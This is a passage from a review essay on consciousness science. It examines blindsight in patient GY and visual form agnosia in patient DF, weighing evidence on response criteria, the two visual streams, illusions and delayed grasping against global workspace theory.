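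Michel and Lau point to tasks in which she reported awareness but performed at chance. In the task with stripes of different orientations, she reported at least a glimpse on 60.5% of trials, but on only 1.25% of blank ones. That gives a d′ of 2.5 for detecting that something was there, although she could not say whether it was vertical or horizontal. This resembles the "blindsense" that Derrien and colleagues describe, which half of the patients in one group showed on a scale that included the answer "I felt something". Such awareness cannot explain accurate guesses about a feature.

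The four-level scale does not remove the criterion problem either, because a patient still has to decide how much experience counts as a glimpse. By the formula above, SL's criterion for reporting a glimpse of the striped patterns was 0.99, which is still strict.

### Wagers

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey (2007) tried to avoid asking patients about their experience by having GY bet on his own answers. They reasoned that someone aware of a stimulus will bet more when he is right. Phillips reports that GY was correct on 70% of trials in a yes/no detection task but wagered optimally only 48% of the time.

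Phillips does not think GY's low bets show a lack of awareness. People who dislike losing money may bet low even when they have a fair idea of the answer. The bets were also a poor test of self-knowledge, because under the experiment's rules GY could do no better than bet high every time, whatever he knew about a particular trial.

Persaud and colleagues (2011) dealt with some of these worries in a later experiment by showing GY weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so that he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. Michel and Lau point out that he placed high bets equally often on both sides, so he was not generally more cautious about his blind field. But his bets on the blind side were less closely related to whether he was right. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing which of his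 answers were right.

Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light by its position, and will score as well as someone who sees red. GY might likewise have used different information on the two sides of his visual field, and applied a stricter criterion to the more unusual kind. Michel and Lau answer that healthy people are not very good at keeping different criteria for different places. They also think that GY, after years of experiments, should have learned to judge a faint but conscious impression better than he did.

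This is good evidence that GY had less access to his own performance on the blind side, but weaker evidence that he had no experience there. Phillips notes that GY's bets may still have tracked his accuracy to some extent, and that information can fade, or noise can build up, between an answer and the bet on it.

### The exclusion task

Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, gave GY an exclusion task. They showed him a pattern of stripes in either the upper or the lower quarter of his visual field and told him to name the position where it was *not*. He could do this in his sighted field. In his blind field he tended to name the stripes' actual position, and he made more errors as their contrast increased. Derrien and colleagues describe his performance as at chance, which understates the failure. According to Phillips, at high contrast GY chose the stripes'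 actual position 62% of the time when told to avoid it and 64% of the time when told to choose it.

Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was not conscious, since otherwise GY would have used it to follow the instruction. They also thought a biased report could not explain their result, because they had not asked for a report. Phillips disagrees, and suggests that GY followed a natural rule of answering as usual but switching to the other place if he saw the stripes. If GY had a very strict criterion for seeing, he would hardly ever switch. A stronger pattern would then produce more errors, because it would draw him to the real position without convincing him that he had seen it.

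Phillips's explanation fits the numbers, but only if GY chose a poor strategy. If one quarter of the field gave him even a slightly stronger impression than the other, he could have named the weaker one without deciding whether he had seen anything. An experimenter could test the explanation by telling a patient to name the quarter that gives the weaker impression. If the patient still named the wrong place, a strict criterion for seeing would no longer explain the errors.

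The result is also awkward for the view that blindsight is unconscious. Phillips asks why unconscious information should guide a slow, deliberate choice of location but not a choice of the opposite one. The original instruction may have set up a pathway of the kind Dehaene and Naccache propose. Errors that increase with contrast fit such a pathway better than chance performance would, because they show that the information was pushing his answers in the wrong direction.

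### Whether a criterion can be part of perception

Phillips treats GY's strict criterion as a fact about how he answers. Michel and Lau think there may be a second criterion, within perception itself. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people do not normally experience a faint elephant when this happens. There may be a level of activity below which a person experiences nothing, whatever they decide to say. If brain damage weakened the signals from GY's blind field and this level stayed the same, he might have no experience of a stimulus even though the signal was strong enough to guide his guesses. The values of d′ and c alone could not distinguish him from someone who saw faintly and was reluctant to say so.

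Independent evidence suggests that changes in perception can shift the criterion, c. In one illusion, sounds make people see extra flashes of light, and this appears as a change in their criterion. In mice, altering the activity of V1 neurons shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. The researchers did this unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, probably too quickly for the mice to have changed their strategy.

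Phillips anticipated this argument. He doubts that the distinction between the two criteria is sound, and he prefers an explanation with only one. He also thinks that a new question or a longer list of answers is much more likely to change how patients respond than what they perceive. This is convincing for cases such as GY's two maps of his blind field, but it does not explain cases where a patient denies seeing a stimulus however the question is asked. The simplicity of using one criterion also matters little if the evidence from illusions and mice is sound, because Phillips accepts that it would be fair to appeal to a perceptual criterion that had been established independently.

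*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* warns that attempts to remove bias can lead to procedures that too rarely classify perception as unconscious, and so miss real examples. In a recent commentary, *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips imagines a future in which every laboratory uses graded scales, blank trials and enough trials to detect weak effects. He expects researchers to keep disagreeing about blindsight even then, because they disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. He cites 2025 work by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues, who argue that where people place their criterion can also undermine brain-based measures of consciousness.

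### Whether the information misses the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache used blindsight as evidence that a whole stream of processing can take place outside consciousness. If Phillips is right, they cannot use it that way. GY might have very sparse content in his workspace, such as "something changed on the right", and still say "no" because having it is so unlike seeing. Such a withheld report would not count against workspace theory, but blindsight would no longer be an example of information that guides deliberate choices from outside the workspace. The theory would still have to explain why GY could not use that content in the exclusion task.

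If Michel and Lau are right, the signal can guide a guess without producing an experience of the feature, and workspace theorists could say that it never caused ignition. Faster movement and higher contrast often make GY aware of a stimulus, which suggests that his unseen stimuli are subliminal in Dehaene's sense, meaning too weak to enter the workspace. But weakness cannot explain every case. Michel and Lau note that DB sometimes performed better in conditions where he no longer acknowledged any awareness, so some of his information may have lacked the connections it needed to enter the workspace.

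The answer may also depend on the stimulus. For movement, GY was equally sensitive when answering yes or no and when choosing between intervals, and he could match the experience to something in his sighted field, so there is little reason to think that this information failed to reach the workspace. The case for a separate route is stronger for faint, static patterns, where his guesses were better than his yes/no answers predicted. But that case depends on whether his unstable criterion caused the missing reports or resulted from having nothing to see.

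## Visual form agnosia: patient DF and the two visual streams

Much of the argument about GY concerns how much evidence he needed before saying he was aware of something. This is less of a problem with DF, who could turn a card to fit a slot but could not report the slot's angle. In several experiments she only had to choose between answers and still failed, so a strict criterion for saying "yes" cannot explain her inability to report.

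Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater knocked DF unconscious in the shower in 1988, a few days after her 34th birthday. When she came out of the coma, she could not recognise common objects, her husband or her friends by sight. She improved a little over the following weeks but was left with *visual form agnosia*, an inability to identify things by their shape.

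Milner, Perrett and colleagues report in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* that DF largely kept her sharpness of vision, colour vision, intelligence and ability to recognise things by touch. She can also see surface textures. But she cannot tell a square block from an oblong one of the same area, and she identified two of 20 line drawings of common objects. She still understands size. When asked to close her eyes and hold her finger and thumb five centimetres apart, she is as accurate as people with normal sight.

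Lack of oxygen tends to damage the brain diffusely, but one area of DF's brain was damaged particularly badly. *Ventral occipital lesions impair object recognition but not object-directed grasping* (James, Culham and colleagues, 2003) found that her lesions on both sides matched the position of the lateral occipital area, a part of the ventral stream that responds to the shapes of objects. In healthy people this area responds differently to line drawings and to scrambled versions of them, but in DF it did not. When she reached to grasp an object, however, an area towards the front of the intraparietal sulcus, in the dorsal stream, became active much as it does in other people.

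DF's primary visual cortex is largely intact, so it may still hold information about shape in what Dehaene calls a diffuse code. Her lateral occipital area is destroyed, so that information could not reach her speech by the ordinary path.

### Slots, blocks and irregular shapes

In the first of the well-known experiments, David Milner and his colleagues mounted a disc upright in front of DF, with a slot that they set at different angles. Her descriptions of the angle had little or no relation to the real one, but she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Milner (2017) recalls in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* that video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

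Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, tested whether DF was simply unable to put the slot's angle into words. They asked her to keep her arm still and turn a card to match the slot. She could not do it, though she posted the same card accurately.

They found the same difference with the width of objects. When people reach for a block, they open their finger and thumb before touching it, and the opening is widest about three quarters of the way there. They open them further for a wider block, which is called *grip scaling*. The experimenters used blocks with the same surface area but different widths, which DF could not tell apart by looking. When she picked them up, her grip scaled with their width. When she had to show the width with her finger and thumb without reaching, her answers varied widely and were unrelated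 to the block.

DF used the same two fingers for both tasks, so damage to the link between vision and speech cannot explain her failure. Information about width reached whatever system guides the hand to an object, but not the system that lets a person use the same hand to give an answer.

A person can pick up a regular block using only its width and orientation. Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994), in *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape in perception and prehension*, therefore used twelve flat wooden shapes with smooth, irregular outlines. A stable grip on one of these depends on the whole outline, and poorly placed fingers let it slip or turn. DF wore rubber thimbles on her finger and thumb, inked in different colours to mark where she first touched each shape. She made 96 grasps. In two other tasks of 56 trials each, she looked at pairs of shapes and said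 whether the two were the same.

The experimenters gave the same tasks to RV, a 55-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged the dorsal stream on both sides.

| Task | DF (ventral damage) | RV (dorsal damage) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming line drawings | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Same or different, matching shapes at the same angle | Unable to tell | 90% correct |
| Same or different, matching shapes at different angles | Unable to tell | 80% correct |
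| Picking up the shape | Stable grip, similar to a healthy person's | Often an unstable grip, corrected after contact |

When DF gripped a shape, the line between her finger and thumb usually passed close to its centre of mass, as it did for a healthy volunteer. RV's grips missed the centre by significantly more. Once she touched a shape, she could adjust her hold by feel.

### One input, two uses

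Two main pathways leave the primary visual cortex. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. That division cannot easily account for DF, whose hand responded to an object's size and shape as well as its position. In 1992 Melvyn Goodale and Milner proposed that both streams process all of these properties, the ventral stream for perception and the dorsal stream for controlling skilled movements.

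Milner and Goodale (2008) use a coffee cup to explain the division between the two streams in *Two visual systems re-viewed*. The ventral stream helps a person recognise the cup and decide whether to drink from it or put it in the sink. The dorsal stream then uses the cup's current size, shape and position to program the reach.

They argue that the two jobs need different measurements. Grasping the cup requires its real size and its position relative to the body. That position is in *egocentric* coordinates, which change whenever the person or the cup moves, so the dorsal stream has to compute them at the moment of acting. Recognition has to work from any viewpoint, hours or years later, so it is better served by *allocentric* information, which relates objects to each other, for example that the cup is smaller than the book and to the left of it. Working out the true size and distance of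 everything in view would take a lot of effort and help recognition little.

Milner defines the two streams largely by their outputs and by the "consumers" of those outputs, a word he uses much as workspace theorists do. The anatomy supports this definition. Dorsal areas connect directly to brainstem structures that control the eyes and to others that control the limbs. Ventral areas have few or no such direct connections, but they connect with structures involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour. A signal could therefore travel from the dorsal stream to the hand without first passing through a system that serves all these other functions.

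Milner and Goodale attribute only some unconscious visual processing to the dorsal stream. A masked word that affects a later answer, for instance, counts as perception in their sense, because the word could have become conscious if the stimulus had been slightly stronger. They hold that the visual information the dorsal stream uses to control a movement cannot become conscious even in principle, though other researchers dispute this. If Milner and Goodale are right, DF's grip depends on what Dehaene calls disconnected information.

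### The reverse pattern

RV had *optic ataxia*, a difficulty in reaching accurately for visible objects. Patients with this condition may describe an object's size and orientation correctly and still fail to open or turn the hand to suit it. Milner and Goodale point out that these patients' reaches go in the wrong direction from the start, which counts against some researchers' suggestion that the dorsal stream only corrects movements already under way.

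The contrast extends to avoiding obstacles. When a healthy person reaches between two obstacles and one of them moves, the path of the hand shifts. DF and SB, another patient with visual form agnosia, made this adjustment normally, whereas IG and AT, two patients with optic ataxia on both sides, did not make it.

A pair of opposite cases is stronger evidence than DF alone. If grasping were simply easier than judging shape, damage anywhere in the visual system might impair shape judgement and spare grasping, but it should not impair grasping and spare shape judgement. Experiments on monkeys also support a division between the two streams. Goodale and his colleagues cite monkeys that could no longer recognise objects after damage to the ventral stream but could still pick up small pieces of food and catch flying insects. In the parietal cortex of healthy monkeys, some neurons that are active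 during grasping respond to objects of a particular shape or orientation.

DF is an imperfect opposite of these patients because her dorsal stream is damaged too. Early scans showed a lesion where the parietal and occipital lobes meet on the left. More recent scans show lesions there on both sides, and Whitwell and his co-authors confirm that the damage and the surrounding loss of tissue have increased since her first scan. In a study of 16 patients with optic ataxia, damage overlapped most in this same region. DF also makes large errors when she points at things at the edges of her visual field, which is typical of optic ataxia, and her grip scaling is poor there.

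Whitwell and colleagues answer that the location of the damage fits DF's errors. The injured region seems to matter most for reaching into the periphery, whereas the area active when DF grasps something in front of her lies further forward. This preserves the explanation of her grasping in central vision, but it also means that some of the best-known comparisons between DF and optic ataxia depend on where in the visual field the experimenters put the objects.

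### How normal are DF's actions?

The 1994 experiment with irregular shapes compared DF with a single healthy volunteer. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and his colleagues repeated the three classic tests with 20 healthy women, whose average age was 36.5, and compared their results with DF's original ones. *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the researchers concluded DF's reaching and grasping were also severely impaired. They also criticised the original studies for lacking detailed measurements of her movements, without which nobody could tell whether she was taking extra time to make up for a difficulty.

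Whitwell and colleagues describe the same comparison as showing slight impairments. DF's grip scaling with rectangular blocks was within the healthy range, but she posted the card a little less accurately than the other women and chose less suitable points at which to grasp the irregular shapes. They then combined several studies of her grasping and found a modest but significant deficit with blocks as well. Her grip opened more for wider blocks, but the increase was smaller than in healthy people.

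Calling DF's actions normal was therefore an overstatement. Both sides agree, however, that she was much worse at the perceptual tasks, and Himmelbach's own data passed a strict statistical test for such a difference. A patient passes this test if the gap between their two scores is larger than the gaps found in healthy people, even if they are impaired on both tasks. In the combined studies, the widths DF showed with her finger and thumb had essentially no relation to the blocks' real widths.

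Both sides also cite a second patient, JS, whose strokes damaged his ventral stream in both hemispheres. Whitwell and his co-authors see the same pattern in him as in DF, while Himmelbach's team stresses that his movements were severely impaired compared with those of healthy people. Both descriptions can be true, because a separate route from eye to hand does not have to work perfectly, especially in a damaged brain. But it must carry information that is missing from the person's other responses.

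### Whether touch guides DF's grip

Someone who picks up a block can use touch to correct their sense of its width, but someone who only shows the width in the air cannot. Thomas Schenk thought this difference might explain DF's success at grasping, and tested the idea in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn* (2012). He used a mirror so that DF reached, with her hand out of sight, to the place where an object appeared to be. Her grip was normal when a real object stood there, but when her fingers closed on empty space, it no longer matched the width of the object she saw.

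Schenk concluded that DF's vision gives her poor information about size in both tasks. When she grasps real objects, she can use what she felt on earlier trials to correct for this. If so, the classic experiments did not show that her dorsal stream measures width accurately on its own.

Whitwell, Milner and colleagues (2014), in *DF's visual brain in action*, used a similar mirror but always put an object behind it. The object DF saw changed in width from trial to trial, while the one she felt stayed the same, so she could no longer learn the visible object's width by touch. Her grip still scaled with the width of the object she saw, and this scaling was well within the range of healthy people.

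A year later, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues (2015), in *Patient DF's visual brain in action*, ruled out other kinds of feedback. DF's grip scaled with the block's width even when they blocked her sight as she reached, so she could not have been correcting her grip by watching her fingers. They also let her pick up each block just after she had estimated its width, which gave her the feedback Schenk thought she lacked, but her estimates remained poor. When the block she felt always had the same intermediate width, she adapted to the false information only as much as healthy people do.

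These results are hard to reconcile with Schenk's explanation, but they do not by themselves explain what he found. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues think reaching for an object that is not there is a kind of mime, which healthy people can base on what the object looks like but DF cannot. In support, they report that healthy people's grip increased more steeply with the object's width in the empty-space condition than in real grasping, much as it does when they show a width with finger and thumb.

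The theory had to change to accommodate this, and now holds that the dorsal stream controls a grasp only if the hand touches something at the end. Whitwell and Buckingham (2013), in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, see problems in Schenk's tasks but also say the dispute calls for a closer look at the role of cognition in both streams. With the new condition, the dorsal stream appears to guide a narrower range of actions than it did in 1991. DF could use the width of a visible object to guide a real grasp, but not when the object was only an image.

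### Whether posting and matching need the same information

Partial broadcast requires the same information to reach some consumers but not others. DF may instead have succeeded at one task and failed at another because the tasks required different information.

Schenk had proposed something like this before the argument about touch. He found that DF did well when a task depended on positions relative to her hand and badly when it depended on positions relative to another object, whether or not she had to make a movement. She was poor at judging which of two targets lay closer to a reference point on the screen, but improved when her own finger rested on that point. She could point straight at a target, but failed when she had to reproduce its distance from the reference point by moving her finger elsewhere.

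Milner and Goodale consider the last task a report made with the hand, and so a test of perception. They suggest that DF improved in the second task by imagining herself pointing at each target. She has used such tricks elsewhere, but nobody showed that she used one here. The disagreement is partly about words, since in their own theory the dorsal stream works in egocentric coordinates.

The problem is clearer in card posting. In *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021) argue that a person can post a card by keeping its edges clear of the slot's edges, which brings the card to the right angle without the brain having computed that angle. In an earlier experiment with a wider slot, about half the participants put the card through diagonally, which left more room at the edges.

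Hesse and colleagues based a new test on the fact that people judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. When healthy volunteers turned a card to match a slot, their errors followed this pattern. When they posted the card through the slot, their errors depended mainly on how far and how comfortably they had to turn the hand. Milner and Goodale could explain this difference by arguing that the dorsal stream measures orientation in its own way and escapes the bias. But under their theory, people fall back on the ventral stream after a short delay, so the bias should then appear in posting too. Hesse and colleagues found no such bias when they made 18 volunteers wait for a second in the dark before posting.

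These experiments tested healthy people, and DF may have posted the card differently. Still, the explanation fits her case well, because she avoids obstacles normally and patients with optic ataxia do not. If it is right, her visual system guided her hand using the distances to the slot's edges rather than the slot's angle. Her failure to report the angle would then be weak evidence that a single piece of information reached the system guiding her hand but not the one producing her reports.

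The blocks provide better evidence, because both tasks depended on width and she gave both responses with her finger and thumb. Even with the blocks, one system could use the positions of the two edges relative to the hand while the other needed the distance between them. Milner and Goodale's theory allows for this, since it says that each stream transforms the visual signal for a different use. On that view, the brain never produced a single finished measurement of width that could have been broadcast to both.

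### Illusions and grasping

If healthy people also measure size in two ways, an illusion might affect one measurement and spare the other. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than the same disc surrounded by large ones. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995) built the display with discs that people could pick up, in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*. The surrounding circles affected people's judgements of which disc was larger more than they affected how wide people opened their hand to grasp a disc.

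Critics including Volker Franz objected that the two tasks were not matched. People had to compare two discs in the choosing task, one made to look bigger and the other smaller, but needed to attend to only one disc to grasp it. When people judged a single disc at a time, the illusion's effect on their judgements shrank to about the size of its effect on grasping.

In *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, Haffenden and Goodale had 17 people pick up a disc and also show its size with finger and thumb, so that the two responses were more alike. The illusion again affected the estimates more than it affected the grip. But Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, observe that studies of the Ebbinghaus display seem to show a consistent effect on grasping.

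Milner and Goodale reply that the hand may treat the surrounding circles as obstacles. In one experiment, moving individual circles changed how far people opened their hands. They also argue that the dorsal stream controls only practised movements. A different size illusion affected people who picked up an object awkwardly, with thumb and ring finger, but it no longer did after they had practised for three days.

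The effect of practice supports the theory, because a single representation of size seems unlikely to become immune to an illusion in three days. However, by 2008 Milner and Goodale expected a grasp to resist an illusion only if it was highly practised, made with the right hand, aimed at a visible target and performed without delay. The illusion also had to arise late enough in visual processing. With so many conditions, an unmet condition could explain almost any failure to find this resistance. The illusion experiments therefore support two separate measurements much less strongly than DF's grasping does.

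### Traffic between the streams

A strict separation would also leave DF's mistakes unexplained. She could post a simple card through a slot, but she fitted a T-shaped block into a T-shaped hole only about half the time. On the other attempts she was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees, as if she had turned the block to match one bar of the T and not the way the two bars were arranged. She also picked up tools and cutlery with a well-formed grip, but often in the wrong place for using them.

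Marotta, Behrmann and Goodale (1997), in *The Removal of Binocular Cues Disrupts the Calibration of Grasping in Patients*, found that DF and a second patient, JW, scaled their grip much less accurately with one eye covered. The size of an object's image on the retina depends on its distance, so the brain needs an estimate of distance to open the hand by the right amount. It can get this estimate by combining the views from both eyes. When one eye is covered, healthy people rely on perspective and other pictorial cues instead. Marotta and colleagues inferred that these cues normally reach the dorsal stream through the ventral stream.

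*The nature and limits of orientation and pattern processing* (1994) had already suggested that DF's hand failed with complicated patterns because the dorsal stream needed information from the ventral stream. Milner therefore objects to the common belief that the original theory described two independent systems. He attributes many of DF's failures, including those after a short delay, to the loss of this information. In 2008 Milner and Goodale admitted that they had oversimplified by implying that the dorsal stream processes only the target of an action, when it must also process obstacles and the moving hand.

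Information also travels from the dorsal stream to the ventral stream, which Milner says the original model did not predict. In monkeys, temporarily switching off a dorsal area that responds to the three-dimensional structure of objects reduced the ventral stream's response to curved surfaces and made the animals worse at telling those surfaces apart. If a similar connection survives in DF, information in her dorsal stream could in principle contribute to what she reports.

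DF can use her movements to help her answer. When she had to pick up a square block and leave an oblong one, she did better than chance, but video showed that she sometimes reached towards the wrong block and then changed course. She seems to have noticed how far her hand was opening. She could also copy the angle of a line if she first traced it in the air. When the experimenters stopped her from tracing, she could still copy the angle if they gave her a few seconds to imagine the movement. When she had to draw at once, she drew lines at random angles.

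In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient with visual form agnosia*, Schenk and Milner found that DF named a block as square or oblong more accurately while she was grasping it than when she only looked at it. Milner reports that control experiments ruled out the feeling of her hand's position and the motor command as sources of the information she used, which suggests a signal within the brain. The advantage disappeared when the blocks had different shapes but the same width.

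This makes it harder to claim that the visual information guiding DF's hand had no effect on what she could report. Information about width could influence what she said, but only weakly and while she was using it to grasp, and it did not become generally available. Milner and Goodale note that in such tasks she is slow and often says she is guessing, much as people with blindsight do.

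## Delayed grasping: how long the visual information for action lasts

If information about a block's width guides DF's hand without entering the workspace, her brain may not be able to retain it. Dehaene and Naccache tentatively include retaining information among the abilities that depend on the workspace, and a separate route could do this only if it had its own store. Several experiments have tested whether patients can retain such information by making them wait between seeing an object and reaching for it.

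### Two seconds without the object

Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994), in *Differences in the visual control of pantomimed and natural grasping movements*, showed DF one of three flat blocks, which were 2.5, 3.5 or 5 centimetres wide and had the same area. She looked at the block for five seconds and closed her eyes. About two seconds later, she heard a tone, opened her eyes and reached. If the block was still there, she opened her hand much wider for the widest block than for the narrowest, with very little overlap between the two. On other trials the experimenters had taken the block away, and she had to pretend to pick it up. Her grip then had no relation to the block's width. The result was the same after a 30-second delay.

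DF still remembered roughly where the block had been. Her hand travelled further when the block had been further away, and it stopped in about the same places as other people's. Goodale and his co-authors caution against concluding much from this, because the positions were 10 to 20 centimetres apart and the widths differed far less. A crude memory might be enough to tell the positions apart but not the widths.

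Ten healthy women also did the task. After both delays they still opened their hands wider for wider blocks, but with the block gone they reached more slowly, lifted the hand higher and tended to stop short. Their widest grip averaged 85 millimetres instead of 93. In a normal grasp the hand opens and then closes on the object, but these women seemed to choose an opening and hold it. Waiting 30 seconds instead of two made almost no difference.

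In another experiment, goggles blocked healthy volunteers' view for two seconds, and the volunteers did not know whether the object would be there afterwards. When the object was there, they grasped it just as they did when they knew it would be. Goodale and colleagues concluded that the brain works out the measurements for a grasp immediately before the movement. Stored measurements would be out of date as soon as the person moved. Someone who pretends to grasp a missing object must remember what it looked like, which on this account requires the ventral stream. DF could not do this because she had never perceived the block's width. But she could pretend to pick up familiar objects from memory, and according to Whitwell and colleagues she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry.

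DF's pointing and eye movements also fit this account. Milner reports that when she pointed at small lights straight away, her errors were similar to healthy people's, but after a ten-second delay they were three times as large. Her eye movements to a remembered position were also much less accurate.

In *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, Schenk and Hesse (2017) call the claim that the dorsal stream cannot store visual information "dorsal amnesia". Milner and Goodale originally thought the stream could store such information for up to about two seconds. Under the later, stricter "real-time" view, the dorsal stream can guide a movement only if the target is visible while the brain is programming the movement.

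### Patients who do better after waiting

If delayed actions rely on the ventral stream, people with dorsal damage should benefit from waiting. AT has optic ataxia after damage to both parietal lobes. *A paradoxical improvement of misreaching in optic ataxia* reports that she pointed at lights more accurately when she had to wait five seconds, whereas healthy people did not improve. Another patient, MH, had trouble avoiding obstacles as he reached, and *Delay abolishes the obstacle avoidance deficit in unilateral optic ataxia* (2008) reports that a delay removed this problem.

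In *Grasping the past*, Milner, Dijkerman and colleagues tested grasping in patient IG, whose strokes had damaged the dorsal stream on both sides. She kept her eyes on a central spot while blocks of different widths appeared to the right of it. When she reached for a block immediately, its width explained 8% of the variation in her grip, which could have been chance. When she had seen the same block five seconds earlier, width explained 43%. When the block had gone and she had to pretend to grasp it, width explained 40%.

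The 43% was a surprise because the block was in front of IG when she reached, so the researchers had expected her to rely on her damaged dorsal stream, as she did without a delay. To find out what information she was using, they secretly swapped the widest and narrowest blocks during the delay on some trials. Six healthy people opened their hands to suit the block in front of them, but IG opened hers wide if she had first seen the wide block, even when she was reaching for the narrow one.

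This is better evidence for two sources of information than DF's failure is, because fewer things can improve a patient's performance than impair it. But it does not show that the better source was a ventral memory. Schenk and Hesse ask why IG would use an outdated memory when her intact ventral stream had current information about the new block. They suggest that she prepared the grasp when she saw the first block, stored the movement and failed to update it. If so, she did not need a visual memory during the delay. They also note that optic ataxia patients who improve after a delay still perform well below normal, and that the results for another patient were mixed.

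### Blindsight after a delay

Blindsight patients provide a more direct test because they report not seeing the object at all. Whitwell, Striemer and colleagues (2011), in *Grasping the non-conscious*, studied SJ, a woman with damage to V1 who was blind in the right half of her visual field. Her grip scaled with the width of objects on that side when she reached for them immediately, but not after a delay. A brain scan showed surviving pathways that bypass V1. SJ is a single case, and a related finding has been challenged. One patient had avoided an obstacle he could not see, but Ross, Schenk and colleagues, in *Avoiding unseen obstacles*, concluded that vision through subcortical routes is not enough for normal avoidance.

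DB showed the opposite result. Carey, Trevethan and colleagues (2012), in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?*, flashed a small striped patch for a tenth of a second at one of four places in his blind field. The patch's average brightness matched the background, so he could not have used scattered light to detect it. DB reported no experience of the patch on any trial. The table shows how far off he was in locating the patches, compared with five healthy people of about his age who could see them.

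| Response | DB, immediate | DB, after 4 seconds | Healthy people, immediate | Healthy people, after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 2.74° | 2.83° | 2.47° | 2.85° |
| Eye movement | 5.25° | 4.53° | 4.08° | 4.55° |

The delay had no clear effect on DB. A tone had signalled when each patch appeared, so he might have picked a place at once and remembered his choice, perhaps in words such as "upper left". Carey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the tone. The patch appeared at the start or end of a four-second interval, and DB did not know which. They concluded that he did not need to make a decision when the patch appeared. Even if the patch did prompt a choice without his knowing why, something he did not report seeing would still have left a lasting trace.

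SJ had to use an object's width, while DB needed only a position. After two seconds, DF also lost the information about width but kept a rough idea of position. The difference between SJ and DB may therefore depend more on how precise the information must be than on whether it is conscious.

### Was it the delay that defeated DF?

In the 1994 experiment, whenever DF had to rely on what she had seen two seconds earlier, she also had to pretend to grasp, because there was no block to pick up. She has trouble with pretended grasps even without a delay. When Goodale and his co-authors asked her to look at a block and pretend to pick up an identical one beside it, her grip no longer scaled with the block's width, even though the block stayed in view. She also failed in Schenk's mirror experiment, where she could see an object but her fingers closed on empty space.

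The same problem affects a study of FS, a patient with neglect. Rossit, Fraser and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired delayed but preserved immediate grasping in a neglect patient*, found that he could grasp normally straight away but not after a delay. Schenk and Hesse point out that the object was missing on the delayed trials. A missing object explains IG's results less easily, because she improved whether or not the block was there.

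Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, tested DF's memory without requiring her to pretend, by having her post a card through a real slot. She could see throughout in one condition. In the others, goggles blocked her view when her hand started to move, when the starting tone sounded, or three seconds before the tone. DF posted the card successfully every time, and in every condition her errors were similar to those of ten healthy women. When she had to turn the card to match the slot without posting it, she did much worse than the healthy women, even with the slot in full view.

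A badly turned card hits the board around a real slot, which gives some feedback. To remove this cue, Hesse and Schenk repeated the test with a picture of a slot on a screen, so the card hit the screen however well DF aimed it. When the goggles blocked her view completely for three seconds, she was still as accurate as healthy people. When only the picture of the slot disappeared and she could still see the screen and her hand, she was off by about 10 degrees after the delay, compared with less than 6 for healthy people. Healthy people were more accurate when the surroundings stayed in view, but DF was not.

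Hesse and Schenk think healthy people remember a target partly by its position relative to things around it, which DF cannot do. This could explain her poor delayed pointing and eye movements in earlier studies, where the surroundings also stayed visible. Seeing the hand may also have helped the healthy people, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. But either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dorsal stream loses its information as soon as the target disappears.

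DF always knew when a delay was coming, so she might have used a strategy to get around it. She could have silently labelled the slot "two o'clock", but only if she knew its angle, which she cannot report. She could also have imagined the movement while she waited, as she has done in other tasks. Hesse and Schenk doubt this because the same strategy should have helped her match the slot, and she did badly at that. It seems harder to rule out that she stored a plan for the movement. Later work on card posting suggests that such a plan might contain only a path that keeps the card clear of the slot's edges.

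The posting results show that DF can act accurately after three seconds without seeing the target, but not that information about width lasts as long. To test that, an experimenter would need to show her a real block, hide it for a few seconds, and then have her grasp it without seeing it again.

### A switch or gradual fading

The real-time view predicts a sudden change in healthy people too. If goggles close when the starting tone sounds, the target is hidden while the brain programs the movement. Movements should then be clearly worse than if the goggles close when the hand starts to move, some 300 to 400 milliseconds later, because by that point the dorsal stream has had the information it needs. Hiding the target for a few seconds before the tone should make movements only slightly worse than hiding it at the tone.

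Schenk and Hesse review the evidence for this. Westwood and his colleagues found the predicted difference in pointing, and errors were about the same whether people waited half a second or two seconds. Hesse and Franz found that accuracy in grasping declined gradually rather than suddenly. The decline followed an exponential curve, like those psychologists use to describe ordinary forgetting. Accuracy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so two measurements taken far apart could easily look like a sudden switch.

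Closing the goggles also stops people from correcting their movements by watching the hand. In Hesse and Franz's work, losing sight of the hand and target at the start of the movement impaired grasping more than a further delay of up to five seconds. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a lack of correction. The decline in accuracy could also come from the fading of a prepared movement, in which case it would be a poor measure of how long visual information lasts.

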